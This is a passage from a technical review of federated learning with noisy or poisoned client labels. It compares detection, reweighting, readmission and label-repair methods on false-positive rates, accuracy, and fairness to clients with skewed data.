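| Clients' reported accuracy, uncorrected | Rahman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0% | 92% |
| Same, corrected for class mix | Rahman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0% | 2% |
| Cut at the round's average error | Ben Ghali and colleagues | – | – | 0% | almost half |
| FLDetector | Dou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | other split | 0% | about a third |
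| Comparison with the round's median | Shrestha and Joshi | MNIST | 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| Same | Shrestha and Joshi | MNIST | 0.1 | 20% | 23% |
| Snowball | Abacha and colleagues | four datasets | 0.5 | 20% | 88% |
| FedGrad | Abacha and colleagues | four datasets | 0.5 | 20% | 43 to 100% |
| AlignIns | Abacha and colleagues | four datasets | 0.5 | 20% | 6 to 58% |
| FLAME | Abacha and colleagues | four datasets | 0.5 | 20% | 31 to 32% |
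| FedSurrogate | Abacha and colleagues | four datasets | 0.5 | 20% | 1 to 9% |
| FL-CLEANER | Ben Ghali and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 1.0, or two classes each | 0% | under 1% |
| Same | Ben Ghali and colleagues | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 1.0, or two classes each | 30% | 0% |
| FLTrust | Rahman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 40% | 44% |
| ClipFL | Morafah and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 50% | 20 to 28% |

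The rates for ClipFL and for the clients' own reports count clients that the server permanently excluded, while most of the others are averages over rounds. Abacha and colleagues' text gives three of the rates as above 31% for FedGrad, 48% for FLAME and 87% for Snowball, but their detailed results show that the FedGrad and FLAME figures are swapped.

FLAME flags about 32% of clean clients on every dataset and under every attack, and Snowball flags about 88%. These steady rates probably come from the methods' settings rather than the clients' data. FLAME must keep a cluster of at least 11 of the 20 clients. If it keeps 11 clean clients, it flags the four malicious clients and five of the 16 clean ones (31%). Snowball's rate corresponds to flagging 14 of the 16 clean clients and training on the other two.

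A low false-positive rate is useful only if the detector also catches the corrupted clients. FLShield flagged at most 9% of clean clients, but it caught a third or less of the malicious ones in 11 of its 12 tests. FedSurrogate did well on both measures, though its result depends on a threshold. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the false-positive rate from 25% to 4% without lowering recall. Abacha and colleagues could choose 0.4 because they knew which clients were malicious, but a server doesn't have that information.

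FL-CLEANER replaces a common threshold that guarantees false positives. Some earlier defences train an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on the internal activations of a clean model. They then flag every client whose activations it reproduces with above-average error. Ben Ghali and colleagues point out that this threshold flags almost half of the clients when none is malicious, since about half of any ordinary group is above its average.

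Their own rule sorts the clients by error and starts from the lowest. It accepts the next client as long as the jump in error is no more than 30% of the range between the lowest and highest errors. Once it meets a larger jump, it blocks everyone above it. Here are three invented rounds:

| Clients' errors | Cut at the average blocks | FL-CLEANER blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7 (all clean) | 1.4, 1.6, 1.7 | nobody |
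| Same six clients and a corrupted one at 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 2.2 (all clean) | 1.6, 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the last round, FL-CLEANER can block a clean client because it stands apart from the others, as a client with unusual classes might. This was rare in the tests, but the attackers there edited their updates directly, for instance by reversing every sign, which produced errors far above those of clean clients. Accidental label errors would probably leave a much smaller gap.

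### Few corrupted clients, many false alarms

Most of these tests corrupted 20 to 50% of the clients, and the share in a real federation may be far smaller. If 50 of 1,000 clients are corrupted, and the server catches 90% of them but also flags 30% of the clean ones, it flags 45 corrupted clients and 285 clean ones, a precision of 14%. Excluding all 330 cuts the corrupted share of the federation from 5% to 0.7%, but it also removes 30% of the clean clients.

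The table gives the precision at the same 90% recall for other cases:

| Corrupted clients (of 1,000) | 30% of clean clients flagged | 10% flagged | 1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 32% | 83% |
| 200 | 43% | 69% | 96% |
| 500 | 75% | 90% | 99% |

With 50 corrupted clients, the false-positive rate has to be below 4.7% for most flagged clients to be corrupted. Few methods in the comparison above stay below that rate on skewed data. A federation of 20 hospitals could ask each flagged hospital to recheck a sample of its labels before excluding it, but a company training on phones could not do that with 330 users.

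### Which clean clients go first

The false-positive rate counts all clean clients equally, even though losing some does more harm than losing others. Suppose that five of 100 clean clients hold 80% of the frog pictures, split equally among them. If the server wrongly excludes three of those five and no other clean clients, its false-positive rate is only 3%, but the joint model loses 48% of the frog pictures it would have trained on.

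Detectors are likely to remove clean clients by mistake because they look for unusual updates. *Coward* (2025) finds that, under strong skew, the malicious client's gradients were slightly smaller than those of most clean clients. The clean clients with large gradients looked more suspicious, and some clean clients had both a lot of data and a very uneven class mix.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) studies clients that hold a rare kind of picture, Southwest Airlines aeroplanes. Malicious clients mislabelled these pictures, while some honest clients had them correctly labelled. Krum never selected an update from any client with such pictures, honest or not. Multi-Krum, which averages several selected updates, accepted such updates only when several honest clients with Southwest pictures took part in the same round.

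The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) warns that robust aggregation can reject useful updates from minority clients, and advises researchers to report differences between clients as well as average accuracy. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) makes a similar criticism of methods that favour clients according to how much they improve the joint model, because these methods give clients with rare data too little credit or none.

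### What the joint model loses

Abacha and colleagues also ran their tests with evenly split data, which helps to show when removal is costly. These are joint-model accuracies on clean test pictures, averaged over three attacks:

| Data | Plain averaging | FLAME | Snowball | FedSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even split | 92.2% | 88.6% | 87.1% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 90.1% | 83.3% | 54.9% | 87.7% |
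| CIFAR-100, even split | 71.1% | 59.6% | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | 69.8% | 56.8% | 44.9% | 66.7% |

Plain averaging keeps its accuracy here because the attack affects only marked pictures. Snowball lost 5 points of accuracy on evenly split CIFAR-10 and 35 points on skewed data. Two clients can stand in for the rest when the split is even, because they have pictures of every class, but with skewed data they may lack several classes. FLAME's loss also grew, from 3.6 points to 6.8, though part of it comes from the random noise FLAME adds to the model. Abacha and colleagues shortened Snowball to fit their 100 rounds, so the full version might lose less.

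Other researchers have measured a much larger loss of accuracy from FLAME. On MNIST, Ben Ghali and colleagues recorded 16.8% accuracy with FLAME under an attack that left the undefended model at 92.8%, and they attribute the drop to FLAME blocking too many clean clients. Abacha and colleagues recorded 98.9% with FLAME on the same dataset under the same type of attack, but with 20 clients rather than 100 and with every client taking part in each round. These results differ too much for either to serve as a general estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using FLAME.

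None of these averages shows the accuracy on each class. The clearest evidence on this is still the test by Karimireddy and colleagues, in which models trained with robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

### What the removed client loses

Exclusion can also harm the excluded client, and the harm depends on whether the client still receives the joint model. Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024) assume in *RAB²-DEF* that a discarded client has only the model it trained alone. They compared two filters in federations that contained both label-flippers and clean clients with skewed data.

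The older filter, DDaBA, ranks clients by accuracy. The newer one, RAB²-DEF, finds which pixels matter most to each client's model in each of the server's validation pictures, and ranks clients by comparing the results. In the RAB²-DEF paper's example of a handwritten 0, a model from a client with skewed data still relied on the outline of the digit, while the pixels that mattered most to a label-flipper's model were scattered over the picture.

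Both filters caught nearly all the label-flippers. DDaBA also discarded about one skewed clean client per round on average, and as many as five in its worst rounds. RAB²-DEF discarded 0.1 to 0.2 per round. The effect on accuracy was as follows:

| Data | Joint model, DDaBA | Joint model, RAB²-DEF | Skewed clients, DDaBA | Skewed clients, RAB²-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, one writer per client | 98.5% | 98.6% | 84.3% | 97.9% |
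| Fashion-MNIST | 88.3% | 88.4% | 76.5% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 85.1% | 75.9% | 88.0% |

The joint models were practically equal in accuracy, but the skewed clients' accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower under DDaBA. A study that reported only the joint models' accuracy would have missed this difference between the filters. On CIFAR-10, the skewed clients' 88.0% accuracy is higher than that of the joint model they were supposed to receive, so the two figures cannot come from quite the same measurement, and the size of the gap is approximate.

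A server could avoid most of this loss by sending the joint model to excluded clients too. The model would still not be trained on their data, so it might do badly on their rare classes. If the federation pays clients for their contribution, excluded clients would also lose that income.

### What clean clients gain when the right ones go

In the same tests, removing label-flippers greatly improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the joint model reached 83.6% with no attack, 14.4% with the label-flippers included and 85.0% with DDaBA. On the handwritten digits, the figures were 96.6%, 42.1% and 98.5%. Even the wrongly discarded clients did better with the filter, since their 75.9% is far above the 14.4% that the joint model reached without it.

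The drop to 14.4% is much larger than label errors usually cause. When Cao and colleagues reversed all the labels of a fifth of the clients, plain averaging lost only about five points on CIFAR-10. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues note that such attackers often enlarge their updates to dominate the average, which may explain the difference. A client with accidental errors would not do this, so ClipFL's gain of about six points on skewed CIFAR-10 is a better guide to what clean clients can expect.

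### Fairness and robustness pull against each other

Researchers measure fairness between clients in several ways. *Attack of the Tails* uses the AP ratio (for "accuracy parity"), which is the joint model's lowest accuracy on any client divided by its highest. A ratio of 1 means that the model is equally accurate for every client. Other papers report the accuracy of the worst-off tenth of clients, or judge a method only by its performance on the group for which it does worst.

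One way to improve these measures is to give struggling clients more influence. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power $q$:

$$u_i=F_i^{\,q}\,\Delta_i$$

Here $F_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $\Delta_i$ its ordinary update. With q = 1, a client with a loss of 2 gets twice the weight of one with a loss of 1. Clients with rare classes and clients with wrong labels both tend to have high losses, so both gain influence. A robust rule that gives less weight to clients with high losses or long updates reduces the influence of both groups. *FedPCA* attributes the conflict between fairness and robustness to this overlap in losses. In its tests on brain scans, fair methods performed worse than plain averaging once some clients had wrong labels.

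Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, measured how often filtering removes clean clients under q-fair training. In each round, ten clean clients and four malicious ones sent updates, with α = 1. H-nobs, a method that rejects the longest updates, rejected 22 to 36% of the updates from the fifth of clean clients with the highest loss. Under the attack that was worst for those clients, it rejected up to 92%. It could not avoid this because q-fair training is designed to make clients with a high loss send long updates.

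FUSE, a remedy proposed by Sun and colleagues, gives the server 20 labelled examples of each class. The server uses them to compute the update that each class alone would produce, then looks for the mix of these updates that best matches what a client sent. A client with only two classes should still match well, because its update is just an unusual mix. The server first rejects clients whose mix adds up to an implausibly large total, then those whose updates no mix matches well.

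Averaged over seven attacks, FUSE rejected 0 to 10% of the high-loss honest updates and 86 to 99.8% of the malicious ones. On CIFAR-10, under the attack that was worst for each method, the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy had 63.6% accuracy with FUSE and 30.5% with FLTrust. All the attackers edited their updates directly. Training on a cat labelled as a dog should produce an update that fits no mix of classes well, but Sun and colleagues did not test wrong labels.

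Ditto, a method that Tian Li and colleagues published in 2021, takes a different approach. Each client trains a personal model $v$ alongside the joint model $w$ by minimising

$$F_i(v)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert v-w\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises the personal model for moving away from the joint one. With λ = 0 the client trains alone, and with a very large λ it ends up with the joint model. The personal model helps a client with rare classes even if the server has excluded it, as long as it still receives the joint model. It doesn't help other clients that meet those classes later, because the joint model has not learned them.

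*FedTilt* (2025) aims for fairness between clients, fairness between groups within a client's data, and resistance to outliers in a single method. It achieves all three in a toy example, but the example has only two clients, so it cannot show whether the method distinguishes a corrupted client from an unusual one.

### Rules for exclusion and readmission

Wrongly excluding a clean client does more harm the longer the exclusion lasts. Suppose a clean client has a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in each round, independently of other rounds. If the server excludes flagged clients for one round only, it loses 10% of the clean updates. If it excludes them permanently at the first flag, it will have removed 88% of the clean clients after 20 rounds. Requiring three flags reduces this to 32%. Under label skew, however, the server tends to flag the same unusual clients round after round, so one-round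 exclusions effectively remove them permanently.

*KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) permanently excludes a client when its trust score reaches zero. Every client starts with a score of 1. In each round, the server measures how far the client's update differs in direction and size from its own previous update, and subtracts a tenth of that difference from the score. If the direction changes by more than 90 degrees, the score drops to zero immediately.

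The score can only fall, so a clean client that loses trust cannot regain it. In tests with α = 0.5 and no attack, this did little harm over 50 rounds, with 83.7% accuracy on MNIST compared with 83.8% for plain averaging. But when attackers switched to honest updates halfway through, the change of direction reduced their scores to zero. A hospital that corrected its mislabelled scans would risk the same result. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method would mistake a client with flipped labels for a clean one, because its updates are consistent. They also note that an excluded client may hold most of the examples of a class.

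A cap limits how many clients the server can exclude, but it does not help the server choose them. Rahman and colleagues needed a cap after the server, using uncorrected reports, had excluded 18.3 of 20 clean clients. A cap can also do harm if the server always makes the maximum number of rejections, as FUSE does with its limit of four per round. When Sun and colleagues reduced the number of malicious clients on MNIST from four to none and left the limit at four, accuracy hardly changed, but the share of the honest clients' influence that the server kept fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

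Readmission gives flagged clients a second hearing. Ding, Yang and Huang (2025), in *FedDLAD*, call the wrongful rejection of clean clients "benign exclusion" and add a step named Pardon to undo some of it:

1. The server sorts clients into a trusted and an untrusted group by how isolated their models are from the others.
2. For each parameter, it reverses the sign of any value far outside the usual range.
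3. It averages the trusted updates into a reference.
4. It measures the cosine similarity between each untrusted update and the reference, and discards those at or below zero.
5. It pardons the n most similar of the rest and averages them, giving more weight to closer matches.
6. It combines this average with the reference, weighting each by its number of clients.

Suppose there are 20 trusted clients and five untrusted ones with similarities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, and that n = 2. The server pardons the clients at 0.6 and 0.3 and averages their updates with weights of two thirds and one third. That average makes up 2/22, or 9%, of the new global update.

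With skewed data, Pardon raised accuracy by 1.0 points on Fashion-MNIST, 1.1 on house numbers and 1.8 on CIFAR-10. With evenly split data, the gains were nearly the same, at 0.6, 1.1 and 2.0 points. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from averaging more updates rather than from recovering rare classes. Pardon's design also supports this explanation, because it favours the untrusted clients that most resemble the trusted ones, and a clean client with rare classes resembles them least. Ding and colleagues do not report how many clean clients the server excluded before or after Pardon, or how well the model did on each class.

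FedSurrogate also readmits some flagged clients at 70% of the normal weight, based on a score averaged over all rounds so far. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy by 1.6 points, more than any other part of the method. For the remaining flagged clients, it replaces the layers that differ most between clients with those of the most similar trusted client, keeps the other layers, and gives the result 30% of the normal weight. A clean client flagged by mistake therefore still contributes something, but if those layers differed because of its rare classes, the replacement removes much of what the model could learn only from that client.

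*FedPCA* also keeps flagged clients in training, but in a different way. A flagged client trains only on the pictures that the joint model classifies with confidence, and the model's predictions replace the original labels. This protects the model from wrong labels, but the joint model is seldom confident about rare classes, so a wrongly flagged client would again lose most of its rare examples.

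## When is it better to keep a noisy client than to remove it?

On evenly split CIFAR-10 data, plain averaging beat ClipFL when the corrupted clients had fewer than about 30% of their labels wrong. Most of those clients' labels were correct, and removing the clients discarded those labels too.

Take ten classes, symmetric noise and μ = 0.5. Half of a client's cats carry the label "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on about 5.6% of them, so the right label is nine times as common as any single wrong one. With $K$ classes, the client's labels behave like a mixture. A share

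$$s=1-\frac{K}{K-1}\,\mu$$

of them act like correct labels, and the rest act like labels drawn at random from all the classes. The client's gradient is therefore, on average, $s$ times the gradient that perfect labels would give, plus a random part that favours no class and mainly makes the model less confident.

| Classes | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
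| 10 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The figures in the table are averages. A client that makes many passes over its data also memorises individual mistakes in that data, so the harm is larger than the figures indicate.

The argument fails when the errors concentrate on a few labels, as in a pair flip with μ above 0.5. With only two classes, as in malware detection, every error is a pair flip, so a client with 80% of its labels wrong trains the model to predict the wrong class.

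Label skew can leave a client with only about two of a task's ten classes. If a client holds only cats and ships, and its errors stay within those classes, every mislabelled cat is labelled a ship. *FedRG* tested this on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1 and 40% of every client's labels wrong. Plain averaging reached 34.2% accuracy when symmetric errors stayed within each client's own classes, and 42.6% when they spread over all ten.

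A noisy client is also more harmful to keep when it holds most of a class. Suppose a client labels 60% of its frogs as deer, and everyone else labels frogs correctly. If the client holds a tenth of all frogs, 94% of the frogs in the federation still have the right label. If it holds nine tenths, only 46% do, and the joint model will probably learn that frogs are deer. But removing this client would leave only a tenth of the frogs to learn from, so correcting its labels would be better than keeping it unchanged or removing it.

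### Keeping and removing compared

The most direct comparison is by Gholami, Haghighi and colleagues (*FedSIR*, 2026). They split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among ten clients and gave some of them symmetric noise. They then trained an ImageNet-pretrained model by plain averaging, with and without the corrupted clients, and compared test accuracy.

| Data | Clean clients | Corrupted ones removed | Kept, μ = 0.3 | Kept, μ = 0.5 | Kept, μ = 0.6 | Kept, μ = 0.9 | All ten clean |
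|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, α = 2 | 3 | 82.2% | 84.6% | 82.2% | 81.7% | 40.9% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 3 | 78.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% | 77.4% | 40.2% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | 5 | 76.9% | 73.7% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 68.9% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | 6 | 56.6% | 57.4% | 56.1% | 55.0% | 51.3% | 61.9% |

At α = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, keeping the corrupted clients was better up to a noise rate of 50%, and removing them was better from 60%. On CIFAR-100, removal became better at a lower noise rate, between 40% and 50%, even though wrong labels are spread more thinly over 100 classes. Removal did less harm there because six clients remained, compared with three on CIFAR-10.

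At α = 0.1, removing the noisy clients worked better than keeping them at every noise rate, which seems to contradict the idea that skew makes each client harder to replace. The last column shows that ten clean clients did no better than the five that remained after removal. The other five therefore had little to add in this split even with perfect labels, which may explain the result. Keeping them could have been better if one of them had held most of a class.

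The removal figure is the same at every noise rate, so it apparently applies to a server that identifies the corrupted clients without error. A real server would also remove some clean clients. The paper's text and results table give different numbers of clean clients at α = 0.1 and α = 2, and the numbers above follow the table.

### When averaging beats robust rules

There is also a theoretical case for keeping everyone. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, a different group from the one behind FedSO, study corrupted clients that have wrong labels but otherwise train exactly as instructed. Two distances matter in their analysis:

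- ξ is the largest distance between any clean client's gradient and the clean average, so it grows with label skew.
- $A$ is the largest distance between any corrupted client's gradient and the clean average.

Suppose a share δ of the clients is corrupted, their updates are at most A away from the clean clients' average, and each clean client's update is at most ξ away from that average. The plain average is then off by at most δA, because the corrupted clients have only a share δ of the weight. A robust rule is off by up to ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is below a third. This error comes from how the rule treats unusual clean clients.

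Suppose one client in ten is corrupted and $A$ = 2. The plain average is off by at most 0.2, and the best possible ρ is 0.125. If clean clients differ by up to ξ = 0.4, a robust rule can guarantee an error of at most 0.05 and is the better choice. If they differ by up to ξ = 2, the best error bound it can guarantee is 0.25, so plain averaging is the better choice.

So the result needs $A$ to be no larger than about ξ. Peng, Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the $A$ that wrong labels can cause in a simple one-layer classifier. When each class's data belongs to a single client, ξ is of the same order as that bound, and their measurements on small neural networks are consistent with this. An attacker who edits updates directly can make $A$ arbitrarily large, and then the argument for averaging no longer holds.

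When $A$ and ξ are the same size, the squared error remaining after long training is as follows, in units of ξ² and ignoring constant factors. FABA repeatedly drops the update farthest from the average.

| Rule | Error | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | δ² | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | δ²/(1 − 2δ)² | 0.016 | 0.56 |
| FABA | δ²/(1 − 3δ)² | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | δ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

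No method that treats all clients alike can do better than order δ², so in this case the plain average is within a constant factor of the best such method.

They tested the theory by training a small network on handwritten digits with ten clients, one of which reversed some of its labels, as in the FLTrust tests:

| α | Labels flipped at that client | Plain average | Trimmed mean | FABA | LFighter |
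|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 94.6% | 80.1% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 94.2% | 78.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.6% |

When up to 60% of the client's labels were flipped, plain averaging was the best of the five rules tested, or within 0.4 points of the best, at every level of skew. Robust rules did clearly better in some cases with heavier flipping, such as the third row. Accidental errors rarely flip that many labels, so these cases matter more for attacks. The main limitation is that the task was easy and only one client in ten was corrupted. In further tests with two or three corrupted clients, plain averaging generally still did best when each class belonged to one client.

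### Lower weight instead of none

A server that suspects a client can reduce its weight. Gholami and colleagues use a rule called distance-aware aggregation, which FedNoRo also uses. The server first sorts the clients into clean and noisy groups. It then measures the distance $d_k$ from each noisy client's model to the nearest clean client's model, sets $d_k=0$ for clean clients, and gives client $k$ the weight

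$$\alpha_k=\frac{a_k\,e^{-d_k}}{\sum_j a_j\,e^{-d_j}}$$

where $a_k$ is its usual weight by number of examples. With two clean clients and one noisy client of equal size, a distance of 1 cuts the noisy client's share from 33% to 16%. Using the nearest clean client instead of the average one helps a noisy client with unusual classes, as long as some clean client shares them.

However, the weight falls so quickly that a client at a distance of 10 keeps 0.005% of its usual weight, which effectively excludes it. In tests at α = 1, the rule slightly lowered accuracy at noise rates up to 50% and raised it by at most 0.8 points at higher rates.

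### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Clients can also train with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, so nobody has to decide which clients are corrupted. Standard cross-entropy produces the largest gradients for labels to which the model assigns low probability, and these are often wrong. Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term that swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. If the model gives the label a probability $p$, the gradient of the added term is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it is about 25 times smaller for a label at 1% than for one at 50%. A rare class that the model has barely learned also gets low probabilities, so the added term gives little weight to its correct labels too.

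Jiang and colleagues propose adding a penalty for overlap between features. They found that wrong labels make the model represent pictures with fewer independent features, and that the penalty improved almost every method they tried.

### Repairing the labels

FedCorr, from 2022, is an early method for correcting labels in federated learning. All clients first train together for some rounds. The server then identifies noisy clients using local intrinsic dimension, a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are on a client's data. Each noisy client uses the loss on its examples to separate those that are probably clean from those that are probably wrong, and relabels the probably wrong ones with the joint model's predictions where these are confident. An extra penalty keeps the client's model close to the joint one.

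The weakness is that the teacher learned from the same wrong labels. In Gholami and colleagues' tests at α = 0.1, FedCorr did worse than plain averaging at every noise rate, scoring 62.5% against 73.7% at μ = 0.3.

FedELC (2024) flags noisy clients the way FedNoRo does, then corrects their labels gradually. It replaces each label at the flagged clients with a list of probabilities over the classes and adjusts those probabilities while training the model. The label on a cat image marked "dog" might become 60% cat and 40% dog, whereas FedCorr would have to choose one class.

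FedSIR, the method of Gholami and colleagues, takes its evidence from the features that the model computes for each picture instead of its predictions:

1. Each client trains briefly, collects the features of all its pictures with a given label, and finds their main direction.
2. It measures how much the main directions of its classes overlap, and sends the server two summary numbers.
3. The server splits the clients into a clean group with little overlap and a noisy group with more.
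4. The clean clients send the main direction of each class, along with the leading directions of the variation that remains.
5. Each noisy client compares its pictures with these references in two ways, and changes a label only if both comparisons choose the same class. It repeats this every 20 rounds.

Suppose the features of cats and dogs point 50 degrees apart, which is an overlap (cosine) of 0.64. If a client swaps 30% of the labels in each class, the images under each label become a mixture of cats and dogs. The main directions of the two sets are then only about 25 degrees apart, and the overlap rises to 0.90. The server can still mistake a clean client for a noisy one, because a clean client with only cats and dogs will show more overlap than one with only cats and ships.

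On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.5, FedSIR reached 83.2% to 84.1% accuracy at all noise rates from 30% to 90%, compared with 78.7% for removing the corrupted clients. At 90%, labels with symmetric noise over ten classes carry no information, so the gain must come from the images. A client with uninformative labels can therefore be worth keeping if someone else can label its data, which requires the clean clients to cover every class between them. Gholami and colleagues tested only symmetric noise and left errors that favour particular classes to later work.

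Exclusion can also be temporary. In *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, Augello, De Paola and Lo Re set suspicious clients aside while the trusted ones improve the joint model. The suspicious clients then use that model to correct their labels, and all clients take part in the final training.

### Selecting examples by geometry

Methods that sort examples by loss have to act in the early period of training, before the model memorises wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues saw such a period when clients had evenly split data and the same noise rate, but not when noise rates differed.

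*FedRG* uses the pictures' features, rather than the loss, to decide which labels to distrust. The clients first train a model without labels to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. Each client then clusters its pictures by their features and calculates how the pictures with each label are spread over the clusters. Suppose 80% of the pictures labelled "cat" fall in cluster 1 and 20% in cluster 2. A picture labelled "cat" that belongs 90% to cluster 1 and 10% to cluster 2 scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. One with those percentages reversed scores only 0.26, so the client treats its label as probably wrong.

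The client doesn't discard these examples. It trains on them through an extra layer that estimates how the client tends to mislabel each class, so that the model itself can keep predicting the true one. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, with ten clients that each had 40% of their labels wrong:

| Method | Symmetric, within own classes | Symmetric, all classes | Pair flip, within own classes | Pair flip, all classes |
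|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 34.2% | 42.6% | 44.4% | 43.9% |
| FedCorr | 39.2% | 35.8% | 40.4% | 36.8% |
| FedNoRo | 43.4% | 40.1% | 46.7% | 43.7% |
| FedELC | 40.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% | 54.3% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 55.0% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 48.3% |
| FedRG | 60.0% | 63.3% | 61.5% | 64.9% |

Every client had the same noise rate, as in the FedSO tests, so FedCorr, FedNoRo and FedELC had no clean clients to find. *FedRG* may still undervalue a client's rare pictures, because pictures that fit no cluster get a low score whatever their label.

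### Clients that abstain

A client with bad data could also decide for itself to sit out a round. Talukder, Rana and colleagues, in *Empowering Clients*, propose a scheme called FedSRC for this:

1. The server takes the training losses of the last round's participants, which reach it anonymously, and sets a threshold at their median plus a multiple of their spread.
2. Each client measures the joint model's loss on its own data.
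3. If the loss is below a personal version of the threshold, the client trains and sends an update. Otherwise it does nothing in that round.
4. A client above the threshold still takes part occasionally, for instance 10% of the time, so that rare data are not shut out for good.

The server never learns which clients abstain because of bad data, and those clients skip training, which saved up to 55% of computation and 30% of communication when many clients were bad. With 30% bad clients, FedSRC reached 78.0% accuracy on handwritten characters sorted by writer, compared with 74.9% for plain averaging, and 50.2% compared with 49.1% on CIFAR-10 with two classes per client. But Talukder and colleagues tuned the threshold to keep 70% of clients, which was the true share of good ones. Even at the best setting on the handwritten characters, about 37% of clients abstained, so at least a tenth of the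 good clients must have abstained too.

The personal threshold is described as making it easier for skewed clients to take part, but the published formula makes it harder. It multiplies the server's threshold by $1-\beta H$, where $H$ is larger for clients with fewer classes. With a server threshold of 1.6, β = 0.5 and $H$ = 0.8, a skewed client has to get its loss below 0.96. Either the formula or the description is wrong, so the scheme's handling of skew needs another test.

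### Eighteen methods in one test

Results from separate papers are hard to compare, so Jiang and colleagues ran 18 methods under the same conditions in FNBench. It covers simulated label errors, mistakes by human annotators and systematic errors from shopping websites. Ten of its 100 clients train in each round. In the simulated tests below, symmetric noise rises evenly from zero at the first client to 0.4 or 0.8 at the last, and α = 0.5. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each class of picture. Co-teaching, one of the methods, trains two networks that pick low-loss examples for each other.

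| Method | CIFAR-10, μ up to 0.4 | CIFAR-10, μ up to 0.8 | CIFAR-100, μ up to 0.4 | CIFAR-100, μ up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 27.6 | 19.6 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Plain averaging | 62.7 | 44.5 | 39.6 | 26.1 |
| Median | 63.4 | 47.5 | 27.7 | 17.4 |
| Co-teaching | 63.5 | 43.6 | 46.3 | 30.7 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 60.3 | 53.2 | 35.9 | 32.1 |
| FedNoRo | 71.3 | 57.3 | 40.3 | 31.4 |
| FedELC | 71.6 | 57.7 | 39.4 | 32.1 |

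Krum did worst because it keeps one client's model and discards the other nine. No method won in every setting. FedNoRo and FedELC, which keep the noisy clients and train them differently, led on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with lower noise, they barely differed from plain averaging, and Co-teaching was well ahead. On CIFAR-10 at α = 1, with noise up to 0.4, the best method beat plain averaging by only 1.4 points, 74.8 to 73.4.

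Members of the benchmark team also created FedNoRo and FedELC, so the benchmark's results for those two methods call for some caution. But Gholami and colleagues, who worked on neither method, also found both close behind FedSIR in most settings. The team's own methods did not all do well in the benchmark, where its earlier method, FedLSR, scored about 5 on CIFAR-100.

### Real disagreements in medical images

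Most of these tests use simulated errors. *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, a benchmark from June 2026, uses real disagreements between labels. Its six collections of medical images include chest CT scans, photographs of the retina and microscope pictures of prostate tissue. In five, several people outlined the same structures, and the benchmark uses one person's outline, chosen at random, as the noisy label and a consensus as the clean one. In the sixth, a program drew the noisy outlines and experts drew the clean ones.

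The images are divided among three to five clients, in most collections by a natural boundary such as hospital, scanner or annotator. Training uses clean labels everywhere, noisy labels for half of every client's images, noisy labels at about half of the clients, or noisy labels everywhere. The benchmark scores the models with the Dice score, which is 100 when the predicted and true outlines match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. It compares plain averaging with four methods:

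- FedA³I separates clients that draw outlines too large from those that draw them too small, and weights their updates accordingly.
- IOP-FL gives each client a personal model that combines local and joint training.
- FedCorr relabels suspicious examples.
- FedSelect learns which examples and clients are most useful, checking against data that the clients hold back.

Averaged over the six collections, the Dice scores were:

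| Method | All labels clean | Half noisy at every client | About half of clients noisy | All labels noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.6 | 69.6 | 67.6 | 65.8 |
| FedA³I | 67.0 | 66.5 | 64.7 | 63.6 |
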